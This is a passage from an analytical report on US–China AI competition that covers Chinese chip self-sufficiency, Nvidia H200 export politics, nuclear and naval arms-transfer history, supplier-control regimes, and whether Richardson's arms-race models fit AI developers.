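That is about three times what DeepSeek used for V3. Udinmwen (2026) reported that LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro, a leading Google model, on several coding benchmarks. Broader independent tests, like those CAISI ran on GLM-5.2, would show whether LongCat-2.0 does as well outside coding.

LongCat-2.0 is a considerable advance on DeepSeek's attempt in 2025 to train its planned R2 model on Ascends. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Smaller models have followed. China Telecom trained one with 285 billion weights on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs (Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026)), and the software company iFlytek says it used only domestic computing power for a model of about the same size (Global Times' *Chinese tech company unveils new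 AI model* (2026)).

Other developers use Chinese chips for only part of the work. The Shenzhen government says a Huawei-led team post-trained DeepSeek's V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend chips, as reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the technical paper on this work, describes an AI agent the researchers built to optimise low-level code for Ascend chips.

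Work like this could help Huawei benefit from a protected market. Nvidia's software is good partly because leading labs have spent years finding its faults. If export controls push those labs onto Huawei's Ascend chips, they will find the faults in Huawei's software instead. Epoch AI thinks this cycle has begun but is still early, because Chinese labs continue to choose Nvidia when they can. The Indian Express mentions a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

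China's own policies helped create the protected market, along with American controls. China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022. According to a Financial Times report summarised in ZDNet Korea's *엔비디아 수출 규제에 中 빅테크, AI 개발 '해외 우회' 가속*, by November 2025 Chinese regulators had barred ByteDance from using Nvidia chips in new data centres, and state-funded data centres had to use Chinese chips. Huawei would have had some guaranteed customers even without American controls.

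### What happened when Washington allowed sales?

The US government has twice reopened sales of a chip it had blocked, which is close to a natural experiment. If American controls were the main thing keeping Nvidia's chips out of China, lifting them should have brought the chips in.

| Date | Washington and Nvidia | Beijing and Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington stops sales of the H20 | Alibaba and ByteDance move more training to South-East Asia |
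| July 2025 | Trump allows the H20 again, for 15% of the revenue | The internet regulator bans firms from buying it |
| December 2025 | Trump approves the H200, for a 25% share | Xi "responded positively", according to Trump |
| January 2026 | BIS begins to review licences case by case | |
| July 2026 | Deliveries are still negligible | Officials decide to allow limited purchases |
| August 2026 | | ByteDance and Tencent receive the first H200s |
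| November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipments | About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong |

An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed, while an H200 matches the H100's speed and has more memory. The Atlantic Council reported that the Chinese regulator cited security when it banned the H20, but noted that Beijing might have wanted to protect domestic chip makers or hold out for something better.

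Beijing was slow to accept Nvidia's H200 chips. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers by May 2026, but deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Beijing then relented a little. Analysts told Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, that it wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Officials were prepared to approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total and wanted companies to run their models on Chinese processors, according to a report by The Information cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

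Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Most of the rest stayed in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. If the figure of 600,000 is right, Beijing was holding back about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei would produce all year. That figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, which would pay for about 80,000 at $30,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the others as sold.

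Chinese companies wanted the chips. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) on the mainland, three times its price a year earlier. The Chinese government was restricting a transfer that both the buyers and the seller's government wanted. The restriction fits the protected-market claim, since officials evidently thought that unrestricted imports would harm domestic chip makers. The government's exception for training also suggests that the shortage was slowing Chinese labs.

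Too few H200s reached China, and too late, to show how licensed sales affect Chinese models. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that Nvidia ended its shipments on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it would resume them.

### Should the United States sell?

People who favour selling chips to China want Chinese developers to depend on American technology. Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)). The best evidence for their view is that, according to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to V4 so that Huawei's chips would run the model well, but didn't give Nvidia or its American competitor AMD the same access. If more labs do this, Huawei's software will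 improve and Nvidia will find it harder to return.

Selling Nvidia chips to China could also deny Huawei revenue. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of a weaker, legal Nvidia chip, with a total list price of over $35 billion. That is nearly three times the $12 billion Huawei expects to earn from AI chips in 2026. But Nvidia's sales replace Huawei's only if Huawei has chips left to sell. A memory shortage limits Huawei's production in 2026, and demand after V4's release reportedly raised the price of its 950PR chip by about 20%. More Nvidia chips would probably have lowered Huawei's prices without much reducing the number it sold. The argument for sales will be stronger when China can make enough memory and Huawei has to compete for buyers.

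Opponents of selling advanced chips to China point to the computing power it would gain immediately. The Atlantic Council put the American share of the world's AI computing power at 74% in mid-2025 and China's at 14%, and called this the one clear American advantage. An H200 has nearly twice the computing power of Huawei's new Ascend 950, and developers can use it with software they already know. The Atlantic Council also expected Chinese companies to leave Nvidia as soon as domestic chips were good enough, in which case their dependence on American chips wouldn't last.

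The events of 2025 and 2026 support the opponents of selling chips to China, for now. China would get the extra computing power as soon as the chips arrived, while dependence on American chips would take years to develop and would need Beijing's cooperation, which Beijing has largely refused. Washington also weakened the case for dependence in April 2025 when it cut off sales of the H20, which gave Chinese buyers a good reason not to rely on an American supplier.

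### What would settle it by the end of 2027?

If controls mainly cause delay, Kimi K4 should arrive in mid-2027 or later, and the gap on Epoch AI's index should average well over seven months for the year. Comparing Chinese labs with one another would be more informative. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas Nvidia chips, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. American companies have accused all four of distillation, so if Moonshot and Alibaba fall further behind than the other two, the rental rule is the more likely cause.

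The efficiency claim is harder to test because American labs rarely disclose their training compute. It would gain support if a Chinese lab matched a year-old American model with much less than a quarter of the compute, since ordinary progress could account for a reduction to a quarter. Outsiders would also have to rule out distillation as the explanation.

Chan's "real benchmark" for the protected-market claim is the performance of models trained entirely on Chinese chips. If CAISI or UK AISI found such a model to be within eight months of the American frontier, that would be strong evidence that the industry can support leading labs. Huawei would also have to make several times the 240,000 chips a year it now builds with Chinese HBM. If it still needs smuggled memory for much of its output at the end of 2027, it will have plenty of customers but will be unable to supply them independently.

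## What do nuclear and conventional arms transfers show about third-party suppliers?

Governments have mostly shared nuclear weapons technology to weaken a common enemy, while middlemen and shipyards have sold weapons technology for money. Buyers often struggled to use what they bought, because skill is harder to transfer than equipment. Advanced chips are similar enough to nuclear equipment for some of the same controls to work on them, but model weights are not, because one leaked copy can supply everybody.

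### Why do states help others build the bomb?

Between 1959 and 1965, France built Israel a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, gave it a bomb design and trained its scientists. By 1967 Israel had probably assembled its first nuclear weapon. Kroenig asks in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) why a state would give this kind of help.

His answer is that the spread of nuclear weapons hurts strong states more than weak ones. By a strong state he means one that could invade the country acquiring the bomb. Once that country has the bomb, the strong state can't credibly threaten to invade. It also risks being drawn into regional crises, and it loses influence over allies that no longer need its protection. A state that was too weak to invade in the first place loses none of this, and it gains if the new arsenal restrains a stronger rival. Kroenig therefore expects a state to be more likely to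 help when:

- it couldn't invade the recipient;
- it and the recipient have a common enemy;
- it doesn't rely on a superpower for its security, since superpowers try to stop such transfers.

France and Israel had a common enemy in Nasser's Egypt, which was helping rebels in French-ruled Algeria. France could also withstand American pressure, according to a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Kroenig's book.

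Kroenig's (2009) statistical article *Exporting the Bomb* found no support for economic motives for selling nuclear technology, although many people assume that poor countries sell it because they need cash.

In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Matthew Fuhrmann studies civilian nuclear aid, such as power reactors and training, using data on more than 2,000 agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He argues that suppliers want to strengthen their allies and their enemies' enemies, and that democracies also favour other democracies.

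### How much does the help matter?

Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, followed every country from 1945 to 2000. He counted a country as having received "sensitive" help if another state had helped it design or build a weapon, given it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it build a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Twelve countries qualified. He then estimated how much this help raised a country's risk of acquiring the bomb at any given time, allowing for its wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances:

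risk with help ÷ risk without help = e^2.093 ≈ 8.1

That is an increase of 711%. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%, to about 4.4 times the baseline. This smaller figure is the better guide for AI because the companies that want chips are already trying to build leading models.

Both estimates are very imprecise, because only nine countries acquired the bomb in that period and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. The standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 2 to 29 times for all countries, and 1.1 to 17 times for those with programmes. Having enough industry of its own multiplied a country's risk of acquiring the bomb by about 31, far more than foreign help did. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Kroenig lists Egypt as receiving French help with plutonium in 1980, but elsewhere cites it as a country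 that couldn't find a supplier.

Kroenig left out research reactors and scientific exchanges because he considered them less relevant to weapons. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Fuhrmann found that even this kind of help made countries more likely to seek the bomb and to get it. His dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, attributes this to the experts and officials that civilian projects create, who can then start a weapons programme. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

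Both men's results could partly reflect what the recipients already wanted, since a government that secretly plans to build a bomb has reason to ask for a reactor. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar countries that got no help, and the estimated effect grew to more than 1,200%. But he could match countries only on measurable traits, and nobody has a good measure of how much a government wanted the bomb.

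### Can help get in the way?

Alexander Montgomery argued in 2005 that countries without long experience of running a weapons programme would struggle even with foreign help. In his 2013 chapter "Stop Helping Me", he argued that help can slow a programme down, because governments that buy equipment may neglect to train people who could build it themselves.

Enrichment is a good test of this because it depends on centrifuges, which inexperienced engineers often crash. These metal cylinders spin at about 300 metres per second to separate the useful uranium. Iraq tried centrifuges and several other methods from 1981 to 1991 without success.

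In 2014, R. Scott Kemp, an MIT professor of nuclear engineering, reviewed past centrifuge programmes and found that small teams with ordinary workshop tools had repeatedly built simple, working machines with little foreign help. He argued that export controls can't stop a determined, moderately capable country from making centrifuges.

Kemp and Kroenig could both be right, since foreign help can save years without being essential. Montgomery's argument also conflicts less with Kroenig's successful cases than it seems to, because the suppliers in those cases sent people as well as equipment. France trained Israeli scientists, and Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was running. *Keep your enemies safer*, Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety technology, likewise finds that scientists must work closely together to pass on the more complex methods.

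AI developers need less of this personal help with Nvidia's chips, because the software is mature and thousands of engineers already know it. Huawei's chips are closer to Montgomery's cases, since DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run on them even with help from Huawei's engineers.

### How the Khan network sold centrifuges

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers back to Pakistan and used them to equip its weapons programme. From 1987 to 2002, he and his partners supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

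The Libyan order was the most ambitious, because Libya wanted an entire enrichment plant. The network filled it in four steps:

1. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, placed orders with companies in several countries.
2. Each company made part of the plant. A factory in Malaysia made centrifuge components from aluminium supplied through Singapore, firms in Turkey provided electrical equipment, and a workshop in South Africa built the pipework.
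3. The companies shipped many of the parts to Dubai, where traders sent them on under false descriptions.
4. Libya was supposed to assemble the plant and run it.

In October 2003, American and British intelligence had the BBC China, a German-owned ship bound for Libya, diverted to Italy, where officials found thousands of centrifuge parts on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December without having enriched a useful amount of uranium. The Malaysian company that made the parts said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. That was believable, because most of the network's suppliers saw only a few of the centrifuge's components.

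AI chip smugglers use similar shipping methods, including front companies, false destinations and repacking in a third country. But they can't spread manufacturing across small workshops, because only a few factories in the world can make a leading chip. Even Huawei, which combined parts from several countries, depended on TSMC for its processor dies.

The Khan network also complicates Kroenig's claim that money doesn't explain nuclear transfers. He treats the deals as Pakistan's, carried out with Khan's help. Pakistan's government said Khan had acted alone, then pardoned him, and outsiders still disagree about how much its leaders had approved. But the middlemen in Dubai, Europe and South Africa did it for the money and had no strategic interest in a Libyan bomb.

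### How foreign shipyards armed three rival navies

In 1906 Britain's HMS Dreadnought, which carried many more heavy guns than earlier battleships, made every other battleship obsolete. By the end of April 1907, British yards had begun building two dreadnoughts for Brazil. Argentina ordered two in 1910, and Chile ordered two in 1911. None of the three countries could build such a ship, so all three bought from foreign companies. The British firm Armstrong built ships for Brazil and Chile and competed for Argentina's order.

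Supplier governments had mixed motives. American diplomats warned that Brazil's ships could destabilise the region and pressed Brazil to cancel them, then lobbied hard for an American yard to win Argentina's contract. Many officials in Britain's Admiralty welcomed foreign orders because they paid for shipyard capacity that Britain could also use. Similarly, Nvidia gains when rival countries compete to build data centres, whichever of them is ahead.

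Argentina's search for a builder also spread technical knowledge. Fifteen shipyards from the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy submitted designs. The Argentine naval commission rejected them all, wrote new requirements that combined their best features, and invited the yards to bid again, then repeated the process. The British naval architect John Biles complained that each round had shown British ideas to all the other bidders. Some of those bidders were German, and Britain and Germany were in a naval arms race, so a purchase by a distant third country may have helped one rival learn from the other.

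Biles protested only after a Massachusetts yard, Fore River, had won with a price nearly $1 million below the British one, so he may have exaggerated the damage. There is also no good evidence that a German yard used anything it learned this way. Developers who distil several American models do something similar to the Argentine commission when they keep the best answers from each. But they can train on those answers immediately, while Argentina couldn't build a ship from what it had learned.

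The naval race between Argentina, Brazil and Chile ended when foreign shipyards stopped supplying them. In August 1914, at the start of the First World War, Britain seized two nearly finished battleships from the Ottoman Empire, one of which had originally been Brazil's third dreadnought. The next month it bought one of Chile's. Argentina's ships, built in American yards, were not taken. A supplier has the most power over a buyer before delivery, but one that rents out computing capacity keeps that power for as long as the lease lasts.

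### Which goods can a supplier control?

Suppliers can control a good more easily if buyers can't copy it, inspectors can find it, and buyers need more of it as time passes. The seven goods in this table differ on all three points.

| Good | Can the recipient copy it? | Can outsiders count it? | Can they trace it? | Does it get used up? | Unwritten skill needed to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
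| Fissile material | No | Yes, by weight | Often, from its composition | Yes | High for a weapon |
| Centrifuges | Yes, with time and a workshop | Yes, if the site is known | Partly, through parts | They wear out | High |
| Warships | Only with an advanced shipyard | Easily | Easily | Slowly, but designs date fast | Moderate |
| Chips | No, without an advanced factory | Yes, with access to the building | By serial number, though smugglers swap labels | Slowly, but designs date fast | Moderate |
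| Rented compute | No | Yes, by the provider | Through customer records | Yes, hour by hour | Moderate |
| Model weights | Yes, perfectly and almost for free | No, once copied | Rarely | No | Low to run, higher to improve |
| Model outputs | Yes | By the provider, when sent | Poorly, through resellers | No | Moderate |

Fissile material, the uranium or plutonium used in bombs, is the easiest to control by these standards. Nobody can make more of it without an enrichment plant or a reactor, and inspectors can weigh it. Among the AI goods, rented compute is the closest match, because the provider can measure it and cut it off. Chips are harder to control because they are small, legal buyers own millions of them, and a chip that reaches a forbidden buyer keeps working for years.

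Model weights are more like a bomb design than like any of the physical goods, because they can be copied. Investigators found electronic files of nuclear weapon designs on computers belonging to the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers who had worked with the Khan network. Switzerland announced in 2008 that it had destroyed the files, but it couldn't be sure that nobody else had copies. A bomb design is useless without fissile material, but someone with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run them, and chips are much easier to buy or rent.

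### What can chip suppliers learn from the Nuclear Suppliers Group?

India's 1974 nuclear test led seven countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members, now 48, agree on a list of controlled goods, require most recipients to accept international inspections, and tell one another when they refuse a sale so that no other member makes it instead. The rules aren't legally binding.

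*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and describes several proposals to control chips as governments control fissile material. Parts of the nuclear suppliers' system would transfer well. A common control list stops buyers from shopping around, as Argentina could among fifteen shipyards. Sharing refusals among suppliers would also help. If other sellers had known that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and had been bound to respect that decision, they might have stopped as well.

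The biggest difference between the nuclear suppliers' group and the chip controls is who takes part. The United States and the Soviet Union were both founding members of the suppliers' group, and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. China is the main target of the chip controls, so they are more like CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Some companies in CoCom's member countries evaded its restrictions. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom's members also had less reason to give up sales as the Cold War wound down.

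A club of chip suppliers could include both rivals only if they feared some other danger more than they feared each other. Hatz cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues see no similar understanding on AI yet. A club of rich suppliers also widens the gap between countries that have the technology and those that don't, which is a long-standing complaint about the nuclear system.

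The group's methods fail for open weights because its guidelines, like American export rules, exempt information in the public domain. With closed weights, one careless or disloyal holder can defeat an agreement among all the others, so governments and companies would do better to protect the weights where they are stored. Sharing refusals could still help prevent distillation from model outputs, if American companies told one another which accounts they had blocked for it.

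### Does Kroenig's argument fit today's suppliers?

Kroenig wrote about governments and nuclear weapons, so applying his argument to AI hardware is a stretch, but its predictions can still be compared with what suppliers have done. His first condition doesn't distinguish China's Asian and Gulf suppliers from one another, because none of them could invade China, but the other two vary more among them.

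| Supplier and recipient | Common rival? | Does the supplier rely on the US for security? | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China to Russia | Yes, the US | No | Supply | China provides drone electronics |
| Taiwan to China | No | Heavily | Refuse | TSMC made Huawei's dies unknowingly, then stopped |
| UAE to China | No | Largely | Refuse | G42 cut its ties with Huawei |
| Malaysia to China | No | Little | Little reason to supply | It limits re-exports but hosts Chinese customers |
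| United States to China | No | Not applicable | Refuse | It bans the best chips but has approved the H200 |

A supplier's reliance on the United States best predicts its behaviour. Good Authority's *Why do states share nuclear secrets* makes the same point about nuclear exports, warning that the end of a security alliance could free a state to sell. If Gulf governments came to doubt American protection, they would probably be less careful with American chips.

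Having a common rival explains much less. Malaysia doesn't host Chinese customers to weaken the United States, and the smugglers in the Super Micro case had no obvious quarrel with it either. Money is the simplest explanation for both, and also helps explain why Washington approved H200 sales in return for a quarter of the revenue. Kroenig's finding about economic motives probably doesn't apply to chips, because a government usually has to decide to give nuclear help, while thousands of firms trade chips every day and a chip can reach a forbidden buyer without any government wanting it to.

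Chinese open weights are a harder case for Kroenig's argument. They may hurt American companies, which sell access to closed models, more than they hurt China, as his argument requires. But Chinese labs also publish weights to win users and build a reputation. If his argument is right, Beijing should become less willing to allow this as China grows stronger and has more to lose from others having powerful models. A Chinese ban on publishing the weights of models capable of advanced hacking would be good evidence for this.

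### How smaller wars spread military AI

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that in wars other than direct fighting between great powers, armies test new AI weapons under real conditions, improve them quickly and pass on what they learn. Its main example is the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and picks out about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet attack drones use small Nvidia computers to recognise targets in the last part of their flight. Neither side has used a fully autonomous swarm, but the war has cut development times from years to months, according to the paper.

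The lessons then spread among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Kempkey and colleagues cite estimates that China supplies 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and that North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Iran designed the Shahed drones that Russia uses in Ukraine. It has used lessons from their performance there to improve weapons it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. All four governments want to weaken the United States, so this exchange fits Kroenig's argument better than the chip trade does.

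But much of what they exchange isn't AI. Electronics, airframes and factory workers would be valuable even for drones that a person steers by remote control. Similarly, Kempkey and colleagues write that armed groups have so far gained human skill from war zones, not knowledge of AI. Training in Ukraine can't explain why drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, because the reports that cartel members had trained there came later.

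Export controls on data-centre chips do little to slow this spread. The Nvidia computer in a Lancet drone is a small module, the kind sold for robots and cameras, with a tiny fraction of an H100's computing power. Sanctions forbid its sale to Russia, but traders can hide such parts among ordinary electronics. Technology also spreads through wrecked drones, which both sides recover and can study to learn the other's designs.

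Kempkey and colleagues think it "close to certain" that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of AI weapons. They are much less sure that this makes war between great powers more likely, partly because cheap drones may help defenders more than attackers. They also accept that armies might be buying many of the same systems even without Ukraine's example. The effect on companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek is probably smaller still, because a drone doesn't need a leading language model to recognise a tank.

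## Do action–reaction models of arms races fit AI?

Action–reaction models describe governments' approach to AI better than the behavior of the companies that build it. These models only partly explained military budgets even in the Cold War. The best-known model also leaves out AI companies' paying customers, their strong rivals at home, and their ability to learn from foreign competitors.

### Richardson's equations

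Lewis Fry Richardson was a British physicist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting. He began to describe the causes of war in equations while serving with a Quaker ambulance unit in the First World War. His model follows the arms of two countries, x and y, over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of each equation is the rate at which one country's arms grow. The constants k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to its rival's arms. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) gives the example of Britain, whose policy before 1914 was to keep a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. The constants a and b measure restraint, or how much the cost of a country's existing arms discourages it from adding more. The constants g and h cover motives that don't depend on the rival's arms, such as an old grievance.

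When both sides stop adding arms, both rates are zero, which gives:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (ah + lg) / (ab − kl)

The race settles at these levels only if ab exceeds kl, meaning that restraint outweighs reaction. Otherwise both sides keep arming without limit. Richardson suggested that such a race could lead to war, though Smith notes that it could also lead to bankruptcy.

Suppose a = b = 0.5, k = l = 0.3 and g = h = 1. (These values are invented.) Then ab − kl = 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, and each side settles at (0.5 + 0.3) / 0.16 = 5. Changing some of the values gives very different results:

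| Case | Values changed | Level of x | Level of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side reacts | k = l = 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Only x reacts | l = 0 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Both react | None | 5 | 5 |
| Both react, and a third party supplies y | h = 2 | 6.875 | 8.125 |
| Both react twice as strongly | k = l = 0.6 | No limit | No limit |

When a third party supplies y, y ends up with 3.125 more than before and x with 1.875 more, because x reacts to y's increase even though it gets nothing from the supplier.

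A supplier could also make arms cheaper for y, which would lower b. This is potentially more dangerous than raising h, which changes the level at which the race settles but can't stop it from settling. If b fell below 0.18 in this example, kl would exceed ab and the race would have no limit.

### Did the model explain the Cold War?

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, as the model predicts when reaction outweighs restraint. But arms lobbies inside each country, or fear of some other country, could have produced the same curve without any reaction to the rival.

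Researchers had a much longer record to study for the Cold War. They typically tried to predict each year's American military budget from the previous year's budget and from Soviet spending. The previous year's budget usually predicted the new one very well, because much of a defence budget pays for troops, bases and weapons programmes the government has already committed to. In 1977 the political scientist Charles Ostrom compared an arms race model of American spending with one based on bargaining inside the government, and found neither clearly better. Thomas Cusack and Michael Ward reported in 1981 that domestic politics and economics explained American, Soviet and Chinese spending better than an arms race did. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said the Soviet Union kept building weapons whether the United States built more or cut back.

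These results don't show that the superpowers ignored each other. Spending that began as a reaction can continue out of habit, and it will then show up in the statistics as habit. American officials could also react only to what they believed Moscow was spending, and the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of that in 1976.

The evidence from other rivalries is also weak. India and Pakistan fitted the equations unusually well from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down around the time both countries went nuclear. Smith reports that most surveys of the field find little evidence of a stable relationship. He also warns that researchers have so many measures, time lags and control variables to choose from that they can keep trying combinations until one confirms what they already believed.

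### What happens when the rivals are AI developers?

In Richardson's equations, k and l represent the incentive effect, while parallel progress and competition at home would each raise g and h. The equations have no term for spillover, so if a follower speeds up because it learns from the leader, anyone who estimates them from spending or performance data will probably mistake this for a stronger reaction.

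Nobody knows k or l for AI. American companies' known responses to DeepSeek's R1 were mostly commercial, and Chinese developers carried on through the pauses of 2026, much as Brown said of the Soviet Union. If American developers react to China and Chinese developers barely react to America, AI is closest to the case in which only x reacts, where the race always settles because kl is zero.

Smith notes that a race among three countries can be unstable even when each pair would settle by itself. With the values in the example, two rivals settle at 5. If a third identical rival joins and each reacts to both of the others, each side's total reaction (0.6) exceeds its restraint (0.5), so all three keep arming without limit. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could be in this position even without China. But if each company reacts only to whichever rival is ahead, adding rivals needn't make the race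 unstable.

Richardson's idea of restraint also fits AI companies poorly. A battleship costs money to maintain and earns none, so a large fleet gives a government a reason to stop building. A data centre earns money from customers, and a company with more customers can borrow more to build the next one. If this effect is strong enough, the restraint coefficient *a* becomes negative and spending grows even without a rival.

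Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator raised a similar problem in 1999 for military technologies with increasing returns, where each additional dollar buys more than the last. Smith explains that such a race can settle at either a high or a low level, so arms control might move it from one to the other. The weaker side also has a reason to choose a different weapon from the one its rival dominates. Cheap open-weight models may be a commercial equivalent for Chinese labs, which can't match American spending on data centres.

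Spending also measures effort better than results, as the comparison between Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's V3 showed. The data cover only a few years, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. A steady supply of new customers and investors could also explain the rapid growth in American spending that looks like an unlimited race.

Governments fit the model a little better, because the American export controls of 2022 were clearly a reaction to a rival. But the controls were meant to reduce China's supply, and countries in Richardson's model can change only their own arms. In the example, cutting h from 2 back to 1 lowers the levels on both sides, though controls can also create a grievance, which would raise h again.

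Under Britain's naval policy, officials knew roughly how many ships were enough. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". That aim has no stopping point, so it's hard to translate into a fixed value of k.

### Is AI an arms race at all?

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official now at CNAS, thinks the competition over AI isn't an arms race, partly because AI isn't a weapon. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) calls it a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and its alliance with the United States, makes the same objection and asks how anyone would measure who is ahead. Hatz found that scholars tend to agree with Scharre about AI as a whole, but accept that the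 competition could include an arms race in military uses.

Scharre's other reason is that armed forces spend too little on AI. He uses a definition that Michael Wallace proposed in 1979, which has several conditions:

- Two or more countries increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time.
- They do so because of each other, and not because of domestic pressures.
- Their capabilities are roughly comparable, and their foreign and defence policies depend heavily on each other.

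Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. Bloomberg Government counted $5 billion of AI research and development in the American defence budget for 2020, or about 0.7% of the total. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Scharre again pointed to AI's small share of the budget, citing a Bloomberg estimate of about 1%, and said that a share that small wasn't even a priority.

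This second argument is weaker than the first, because a small share can still be growing quickly. The Pentagon's AI budget request, which uses a narrower count than Bloomberg's, grew by about 31% a year from 2021 to 2024, before adjusting for inflation. Wallace's threshold applies to total military spending, which an arms race confined to AI would barely change in its early years. Doubling AI's share from 1% to 2%, for example, would raise the total by only 1%.

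Private money is also moving into military technology. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that private defence investment exceeded $48 billion in 2025, driven by large funding rounds for AI and drone companies. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the think tank, Bego (2026) argues that current trends could lead to a race among more countries, with security playing a larger part. China's military spending on AI is much harder to see. A 2021 estimate put it above $1.6 billion a year, but a single figure can't show how fast it is growing.

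### What does $725 billion of commercial spending change?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of it pays for data centres and their equipment. The total is about equal to the American defence budget for 2020, and 145 times the $5 billion that Bloomberg counted for military AI.

If this spending counted, the American side would easily pass Wallace's test for growth, but it fails his other conditions. It isn't military spending, and China has nothing similar, possibly in part because of export controls. Alibaba's three-year plan averages about $18 billion a year. There is also no good evidence that China is the main cause of the American spending. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same cloud customers and would have strong reasons to build data centres even if no Chinese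 lab existed.

Scharre anticipated this point, writing that including private investment would give larger figures but make "arms" an even worse description, since most of the money doesn't go into weapons. He is right about the name, but the $725 billion weakens any suggestion that too little money is involved for the competition to be dangerous. A government can use commercial chips and models for military work, so a cautious rival might count them as potential military power.

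How much new AI models should worry a rival country depends on how quickly armed forces can use them. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the American military is perhaps five to ten years behind the frontier in adopting AI, so a lead of six to twelve months between labs makes no difference to it. In his view, the contest is over who can put the technology to use. If he is right, generals have little reason to press OpenAI or DeepSeek to work faster. Hacking may be an exception, because an intelligence agency could start using a better model without redesigning weapons or retraining an army.

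Over several decades, commercial AI could matter more to military power than any defence budget. Scharre notes that income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, while in Russia, which industrialised late, it rose by only 7%. European countries turned their industrial strength into military power. That history is a good reason for governments to spread AI through their economies, as Beijing says it wants to do, but not much reason to care which country releases the next model first.

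### Races in quantity and in quality

In 1958 the American political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished quantitative arms races, in which each side adds more of the same weapons, from qualitative ones, in which each side replaces its weapons with better ones. Huntington thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war, because they take a growing share of each country's resources until one side wants to end the contest. A qualitative race doesn't necessarily cost more each year. It also tends to make the rivals more equal, because a new weapon can erase the leader's advantage in old ones. HMS Dreadnought, for example, reduced the value of Britain's own older battleships and gave Germany a better chance of catching up.

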